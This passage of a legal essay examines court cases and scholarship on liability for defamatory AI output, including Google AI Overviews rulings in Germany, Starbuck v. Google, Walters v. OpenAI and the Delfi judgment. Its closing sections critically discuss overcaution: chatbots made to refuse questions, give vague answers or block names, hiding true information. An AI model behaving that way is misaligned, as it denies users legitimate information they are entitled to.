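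On the Digital Services Act, LG München I held that Google could not rely on the hosting exemption because it had done more than host. The court also noted that the exemption leaves judges free to order a service to stop a violation. The publishers wanted only an order of that kind, so the classification would matter more in a claim for damages. (The GDPR did not help them, because it protects people and not companies.)

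The injunction, which is not limited to Germany, bars Google from repeating eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Google had already changed the overview, but it had made no binding commitment and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. For most of the damaging factual claims, the court required Google to show that they were probably true, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough.

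The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The judges did not think this damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other concerned the claim that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and collected debts. The judges said neither overview contained this claim, although the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with almost those words.

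LG München I did not cite *Delfi*, and it cited Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights only when describing in general how German courts balance reputation against freedom of expression. In its own balancing, the court accepted that Google could rely on freedom of expression but gave this little weight. It reasoned that an algorithm had produced the opinions in the overview, so they expressed nobody's conviction and were mainly part of Google's business.

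Google said, "We disagree with the ruling and plan to appeal," according to the German website Xpert.Digital. As of early December 2026, no appeal court appears to have ruled.

### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court declined to treat texts written by Google's AI as Google's own content. In LG Berlin II (2026), a company in a perfume group wanted to stop Google from naming its brands in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a version of the search engine that answers questions and follow-ups. When users asked for "scent twins" (cheaper imitations) of a branded perfume, the AI listed some and linked to the sellers. The company alleged trade mark infringement and unfair competition.

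The Berlin judges rejected both claims. A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use. The judges held that a reasonably attentive user understands an AI answer as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content, so Google did not need to distance itself from the text. They also held that Google did not control the answer's content, which depended on what other people had published. Advertisements for imitations appeared above some of the overviews, but this made no difference. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine does not compete with a perfume seller.

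*KI Flash* (2026), from the German law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the two judgments do not necessarily conflict. The AI texts in the Berlin case largely kept to what the search results contained, while the overviews in the Munich case included invented connections and advice. The legal questions also differed, because publishing a damaging falsehood about a business is a separate matter from using its name to sell something.

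That explains the different outcomes, but not all the differences in reasoning. The Munich judges held Google responsible because only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges cleared it because it does not steer the result. Both descriptions are accurate, since Google designs the system but does not choose each sentence. The judges also disagreed about whether ordinary users see an AI summary as a statement by Google. The Berlin case does not show whether Google would be liable after a complaint, because the perfume company expressly did not rely on any failure by Google to act on one.

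Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the German rulings as converging on provider liability. It cites a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication and competition-law decisions from Frankfurt and Hamm, but not the Berlin judgment, which weakens the claim. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may therefore address the question.

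### Starbuck v. Google

The publishers in Munich did not have to show that Google was at fault, because German law does not require fault for an injunction. In the United States, fault is often the hardest part of a defamation claim to prove. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

In December 2023, Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X (formerly Twitter), and a Google employee replied, but two months later she told him that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its Gemini products that month. Starbuck's lawsuit concerns 22 later statements that he says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that he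 had raped a minor, abused an ex-wife who does not exist and shot a man in the leg. He says the tools also invented sources for such claims. Google does not argue that any of the statements are true. Its legal department had received two written complaints from him before the first of the 22 statements.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, an easier test to meet than the one in US federal courts.

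Google argued first that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else saw the statements. He replied that two people had asked him about similar claims and that Google's AI had reported giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its figures. Adams found that the figure could be right and allowed the claim to continue. She also held that Starbuck's fear of attacks on himself and his family was enough to claim damages.

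The dispute over fault was about what Google's staff knew. A plaintiff suing a company must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google said that its disclaimers ruled out malice and that Starbuck had not revealed what his complaints contained. Adams held that the complaints might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who might then have done nothing. She could not assess the disclaimers because nobody had yet shown what they said or who saw them.

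Starbuck also relied on an answer in which the AI "admitted" to a bias engineered to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own design is weak evidence, since a system that generates a false criminal record can also generate a false account of how it was built. The written complaints are a firmer basis for the claim if Starbuck can show what was in them and who read them.

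The court did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for purposes of its motion that it can. The court also left open whether disclaimers protect a provider, who at an AI company must know that a statement is false, and what that person would have had to do about it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the best-known US decision in an AI company's favour. On 19 May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, a Georgia state court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included the false claim that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement.

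The judge gave three independent reasons for rejecting Walters's claim. The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning in context. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could invent things, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and worked out within 90 minutes that it was false, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking.

The second was that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that OpenAI had been negligent in releasing a system it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. He also had not challenged OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", so he could not show actual malice either.

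The court's third reason was that Walters had admitted he suffered no damage. He also could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, welcomed the result but thought the claim was so weak that the decision offers only limited guidance. He noted that if disclaimers alone were enough to defeat a claim, no lawsuit of this kind could succeed. The Georgia court did not have to rule that they were, since the only person who read the false statement did not believe it. Its decision does not settle what happens when a reader believes a false accusation, or when the output continues after the company receives a complaint. Starbuck alleges both, and Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because of his complaints to Google.

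The Georgia and Munich courts also treated disclaimers differently. The Georgia judge asked what one experienced journalist would have believed after repeated warnings, while the Munich judges considered people who read a summary containing no warning. A provider could therefore reduce its risk in both places by putting a clear warning beside each answer, though the Munich judges did not say this would be enough.

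### Whether Section 230 covers AI output

Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content it helped create or develop. A chatbot composes its answers, so the company behind it seems to have created them at least in part. In *Can AI Libel You?*, the American legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer (2026) conclude that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. Baughman takes the same view in *Defamation by chatbot*, but she has an interest in the answer because she is one of Starbuck's lawyers.

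The argument for Section 230 immunity is strongest when an AI system accurately summarises someone else's falsehood. Suppose a newspaper's website wrongly reports that a man has a conviction for fraud, and a search engine's AI repeats this in different words with a link. Under the material contribution test in *Roommates.com*, the search engine could keep its immunity, because the newspaper supplied the false claim and rewording it arguably contributes nothing to the falsehood. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably extend Section 230 as far as they could, and that some had already protected companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no such immunity, but another senator's objection blocked it.

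The argument is much weaker when the system adds the falsehood. In *Walters*, ChatGPT was supposed to summarise a real legal document, but the accusation against Walters was not in it. Starbuck says that even the sources were fake. In such cases the company cannot point to another "information content provider". If courts accept the argument only for accurate summaries, they will have to compare the output with its sources, as the Munich judges expected Google to do. Borderline cases would remain, such as a summary that repeats an accusation but omits the denial printed beside it.

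In March 2026, a US federal court refused in *Bouck v. Meta* to apply Section 230 to advertisements on Facebook because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the court later dismissed the case anyway, because federal securities law overrode the claims. The March ruling took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out, so the court made no finding about what the AI had contributed.

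Neither defamation case tested the question. Adams's opinion lists three arguments Google made for dismissal, on publication, actual malice and damages, and does not mention Section 230. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* does not include Section 230 among OpenAI's arguments for dismissal in *Walters*, and none of the judge's three reasons depends on it. The Delaware ruling does not prevent Google from raising Section 230 later in the case.

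## Whether Delfi's reasoning applies to AI output

The Munich judges held Google responsible for its AI summaries without citing *Delfi*. Two scholarly articles on generative AI cite the judgment, but neither uses it to argue that a company should be liable for what its AI system writes.

### Where Delfi appears in writing about AI

Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* (2025) asks whether free speech law in Europe and the United States covers the output of systems such as ChatGPT. Bassini cites *Delfi* once, in a footnote with *MTE*, *Pihl* and *Sanchez*, to show that rules on intermediaries' liability for other people's content affect freedom of expression. Bassini then distinguishes AI systems from these intermediaries because AI systems help produce content that no third party created.

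*LLMs as media technology* (Bouché, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) discusses newsrooms that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It quotes the *Delfi* dissent on the internet's value for public debate. It cites the judgment for the idea that a more powerful medium can do more harm, so the press may have to take more care when using it.

The *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes from the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg court's parent organisation, but does not bind the judges. It says that, as of December 2025, the Court had not ruled on a case about generative AI. Its section on Article 10 does not cite *Delfi*. The section repeats the Court's description of the internet as an "unprecedented platform" for expression, which also appears in *Delfi*, but the endnote cites a case about police DNA records.

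Anyone who wants to argue from *Delfi* to AI providers therefore has to build the argument from the judgment itself. Neither article makes it.

### Comments that readers write with AI

*Delfi* applies directly when a reader uses AI to write a comment. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a threat against a ferry owner and posts the result under a news article. The reader chose to publish it, the portal stores it, and none of the four factors depends on how the commenter produced the words. The hosting exemption can also cover the comment, because a user provided it. Someone who sets up a program to post comments automatically is still a third party to the portal.

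AI makes moderation harder. One person can use it to produce thousands of abusive comments in different words, so a word filter like Delfi's would catch even fewer of them. A court might then expect a large portal to have a better filter. A realistic fake photograph of the ferry owner in handcuffs is harder to judge, because a moderator may be unable to tell that it is false, and in that case it is not clearly unlawful.

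### The argument from control and profit

It is less obvious what *Delfi* means for text that a company's own AI system produces. The argument for liability runs as follows:

1. A state may hold a portal liable for strangers' comments, which the portal did not write.
2. An AI provider has more control over its system's words than a portal has over its readers' words, and it also profits from them.
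3. Liability for AI output is therefore easier to justify.

The Grand Chamber accepted Delfi's liability only for clearly unlawful comments that the company had failed to remove without delay. Anyone applying *Delfi* to AI output has to keep those conditions or explain why they no longer matter.

The claim about control is mostly right. A provider chooses the training data, adjusts the model to people's preferences, adds filters and designs the product. Delfi had no comparable control over its readers. The usual reply is that the provider does not choose each sentence. In *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009), an English judge accepted a similar point about Google's search snippets, which had attached words like "scam" to a company's services. No human had reviewed the snippets, and Google had no simple way to make sure the words never came back. The judge held that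 Google was not the publisher of the snippets, even after a complaint.

Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, consider that decision questionable today because companies deliberately program and tune their algorithms to serve commercial goals. An Australian court rejected the decision for much the same reason. *Delfi* supports their view. The Estonian courts found that Delfi controlled the comments on its site because it set the rules and could delete comments that broke them, although nobody at Delfi had read the comments about L. If that is enough control, an AI provider also has enough control over its system's output.

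But the English judge's remark about the button still matters, because Delfi could delete a comment permanently, whereas an AI provider often cannot guarantee that its system will never repeat a claim. The provider has more control than Delfi had before the words appear but less afterwards, and *Delfi* was mainly about what the company did after the comments were posted.

Delfi earned advertising revenue from visits, and AI companies similarly profit by charging for access to their systems. But an angry comment could bring Delfi more traffic, while a false answer makes a chatbot less useful. Market pressure might therefore discourage some false answers, as liability would. It will do little to protect someone in the position of the ferry owner in Delfi, because a reader who believes a false answer has no reason to stop using the chatbot.

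### If the output is the provider's own content

One objection is that *Delfi* concerns third-party speech. If the law treats AI output as the provider's own content, the provider is in the position of Delfi as publisher of its article about the ice roads, not as host of the comments below it. A victim could then rely on ordinary defamation law and would not need *Delfi*.

In that situation the judgment might be more useful to the provider. The limits on Delfi's liability made sense because readers had written the comments. An AI company that obtained the same limits for its own statements would be better off than a newspaper.

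Whether AI output counts as the provider's own content is still disputed, although Binns and Edwards report a scholarly consensus that AI providers are not hosts. The hosting exemption covers information that users supply, but people who question a chatbot are requesting information. Bassini is less certain. He likens the output to the provider's own product, but finds it hard to call the company a pure content provider when it neither knows nor controls what a particular answer will contain.

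Bassini would prefer a system in which people report unlawful output and the provider then corrects it, partly because direct liability could deter start-ups, which are less able than large companies to afford litigation. He also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila to treat language models as search engines under the Digital Services Act, whose definition of a search engine covers services that return results "in any format". Bassini doubts that the legislators intended the definition to include language models. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2024) argues more broadly that generative AI is the next step after search engines and social media, and would adapt the rules for those services to it.

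If a court treated an AI provider as an intermediary, as the Berlin judges came close to doing, *Delfi* would help victims. The provider could not claim that Article 10 always protects it until someone complains, because *Delfi* allowed liability for clearly unlawful comments without notice. The argument from control and profit is best used here, as a fallback for victims who fail to show that the output is the company's own content, though it remains subject to the judgment's limits. In the EU, a provider that counted as a host could also rely on the hosting exemption, even where Article 10 would permit liability.

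### A chatbot and a ferry owner

News chatbots already exist. Bouché and colleagues mention one on the German site BILD and another that the Dutch site NU.nl offered for questions about the 2024 US election. Suppose a portal like Delfi adds a chatbot, and a reader asks it who runs the ferries to the islands. The chatbot falsely replies that a court convicted the ferry company's owner of fraud. The owner sues the portal, and the judges decide to apply the four *Delfi* factors.

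Delfi's reasoning about context fits the portal's chatbot closely. The portal is a professional publisher that introduced the chatbot to attract readers, and it chose which articles the chatbot can draw on. It probably did not build the underlying model. Bouché and colleagues know of only one news organisation, Bloomberg, that has developed its own model from scratch, and they warn that editors often cannot see how a supplier's model works. The portal therefore shares control with the supplier, which is a reason to let the owner sue either company rather than to excuse both.

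**Liability of the authors.** L. could at least try to find the people who had abused him, but the ferry owner has no human author to look for, because the reader asked an innocent question and no employee wrote the answer. Nobody is liable unless one of the two companies is. The Munich judges relied on the same gap in liability, and the argument is stronger here than in *Delfi*, where there were human commenters and Estonian procedure sometimes identified them.

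The analogy fails on the measures taken by the company. The worst comments about L. were clearly unlawful, but a sentence about a fraud conviction looks like ordinary news. It is lawful if accurate, and only someone who checks the facts can tell whether it is true. *Delfi* therefore gives little support for making the portal liable before it knows of the error. *MTE*, which accepted notice and take-down for milder comments, is a better guide.

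The portal has one advantage over Delfi's moderators because it can identify the articles the chatbot used and run software to check whether any of them mentions a conviction. If none does, the answer is unsupported, even if it is true. A court could reasonably expect a portal to make that check, but this would be a new standard rather than the one in *Delfi*. Giving a chatbot access to sources does not ensure that they support its answers. According to the Council of Europe, a BBC test of four AI assistants on questions about the news, published in February 2025, found that 60% of the claims in their answers went at least partly beyond the sources they cited. That test is about two years old, so the figure is a poor guide to current error rates.

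**Consequences for the company.** A large portal could easily pay an award of €320, but *MTE* treated the basis of liability as more important than the sum. A small portal that risked a lawsuit over every wrong answer might switch its chatbot off. Readers would then lose a way to search the news, whereas they lose a place to express themselves when a comments section closes.

### Why removal has no exact equivalent

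Everyone who opened Delfi's article could see the comments about L. for six weeks. The chatbot's answer may have only one reader. The Council of Europe uses the phrase "audience of one" for information that an AI system tailors to each user. The next person to ask about the ferries gets a new answer, which may repeat the accusation, change it or leave it out, because language models generate text partly at random and a small change in the question can also change the answer.

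Any reader of Delfi's site could report a comment, and L.'s lawyers could read all of them. Only the user sees the chatbot's answer, and the user probably does not know it is false. The ferry owner may never hear of it. The *Delfi* majority held that a large portal can monitor comments more easily than a victim can. That point is even stronger for chatbots if the company keeps records of the answers, because outsiders cannot search them.

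The distinction in paragraph 153 of *Delfi* between removing a comment and preventing it is also hard to apply to a chatbot. Deleting an answer from one reader's chat history does very little to protect the person accused. The portal has to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation, which is a duty of prevention. But a duty to stop one known falsehood is much narrower than the general duty that worried four of the *Delfi* judges, and it resembles the Munich injunction against Google.

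Some chatbots built into social networks publish their answers where every user can see them. These answers are fixed text that can be deleted, so the judgment's reasoning about removing content promptly applies to them.

### Filters, corrections and blocked names

If prevention replaces removal, the factor about the company's measures must cover different tools. A provider can instruct the model not to make accusations about people, or check each answer before the user sees it. For the clearest cases, such as threats, an automatic check is close to what the Grand Chamber expected of Delfi. Binns and Edwards warn that instructions to the model are not foolproof and can make it less useful to people with legitimate questions about someone.

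A complaint gives the provider more specific information. If the ferry owner sends proof that he has no criminal record, the provider can recognise the falsehood much more easily, and if it then does nothing, its position is more like Delfi's. The provider could add the correction to the material the chatbot consults and test the chatbot with differently worded questions. Changing the model itself is harder. Binns and Edwards cite research that located individual facts inside a language model, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, but they consider it an open question how well providers can erase or correct information about a person.

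Blocking answers about a named person is simpler. In 2023 the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff found that ChatGPT was producing false statements that he was dead, and he asked OpenAI to erase his data. By his account, the company instead blocked ChatGPT from responding to prompts containing his name. He called this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete two models. That demand was extreme, but his objection to the filter had merit. A filter on the ferry owner's name would not catch the question in the example, which asked only who runs the ferries.

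None of these measures is certain to work, so a rule that required perfect prevention would amount to strict liability. A more sensible test would be whether the provider made it easy to complain, investigated promptly and checked that its correction worked. Binns and Edwards expect that a victim would rather stop the statement from reappearing than win a small award.

### The risk to true statements

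The *Delfi* dissenters' worry about collateral censorship applies to AI providers too. A provider that fears liability can make its system refuse questions or answer them vaguely. Commenters notice when a portal deletes their comments, but this kind of censorship can be harder to detect because someone who receives a vague answer about the ferry owner does not know what the chatbot would otherwise have said.

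Name filters are especially crude. Binns and Edwards mention a US lawsuit over AI output that attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert with the same name. A filter on that name would protect the expert but also hide true information about the terrorist. In the ferry example, a filter would block questions about the owner's public contracts, and it would remain even if a court later did convict him. Powerful people would have a reason to complain about accurate answers as well as false ones.

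Providers also have a commercial reason not to block too much, because a chatbot that refuses too many questions loses customers. This may keep chatbots answering questions about presidents and celebrities, whom many users ask about, but it does little for questions about a local ferry owner. The Council of Europe warns that automated filters without human oversight are particularly likely to harm freedom of expression, and recommends proportionality and independent review. For a provider, proportionality would mean correcting the false claim first and blocking the name only if the correction fails.

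### Whose freedom of expression is at stake

Delfi could complain to the Strasbourg court because Article 10 protected its own freedom to impart information. It is less clear how far an AI provider could rely on Article 10 in the same way. Companies can have rights under Article 10, but Bassini doubts that an AI system's output can sensibly count as its programmers' speech, since the system may produce things they never anticipated. Bouché and colleagues accept that Article 10 can protect a company's use of new technology, but think AI providers are unlikely to receive the stronger protection the press enjoys.

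Both papers give more weight to the systems' users. Article 10 also protects the right to receive information, and in *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015) the Court let law professors challenge a ban on YouTube, although the ban was not directed at them. Bassini argues that a state restriction on what a chatbot may answer could similarly interfere with its users' rights. The state could still prohibit defamatory answers, but it would have to justify the restriction in the usual way.

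The Council of Europe treats the matter as unsettled. It suggests considering how far a person directed the output, how the provider designed the system, what the output conveys and how closely the output follows the user's request. It adds that these factors are not meant to give AI-generated content any "quasi-human right". By these criteria, the fraud accusation deserves little protection because nobody intended to make it and the reader had not asked about crimes.

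The outcome may depend on which right a court relies on. The right to receive information is a weak defence against liability for the false answer, because a reader who wants to know about the ferries gains nothing from a false report of a conviction. It is a much stronger objection to a filter that hides everything about the owner. The news portal can also invoke its own right to impart information, an argument that a general AI provider may lack, since Bouché and colleagues consider a newsroom's use of language models part of press freedom. They add that the press must still obey defamation law, and using a chatbot would not excuse the portal.
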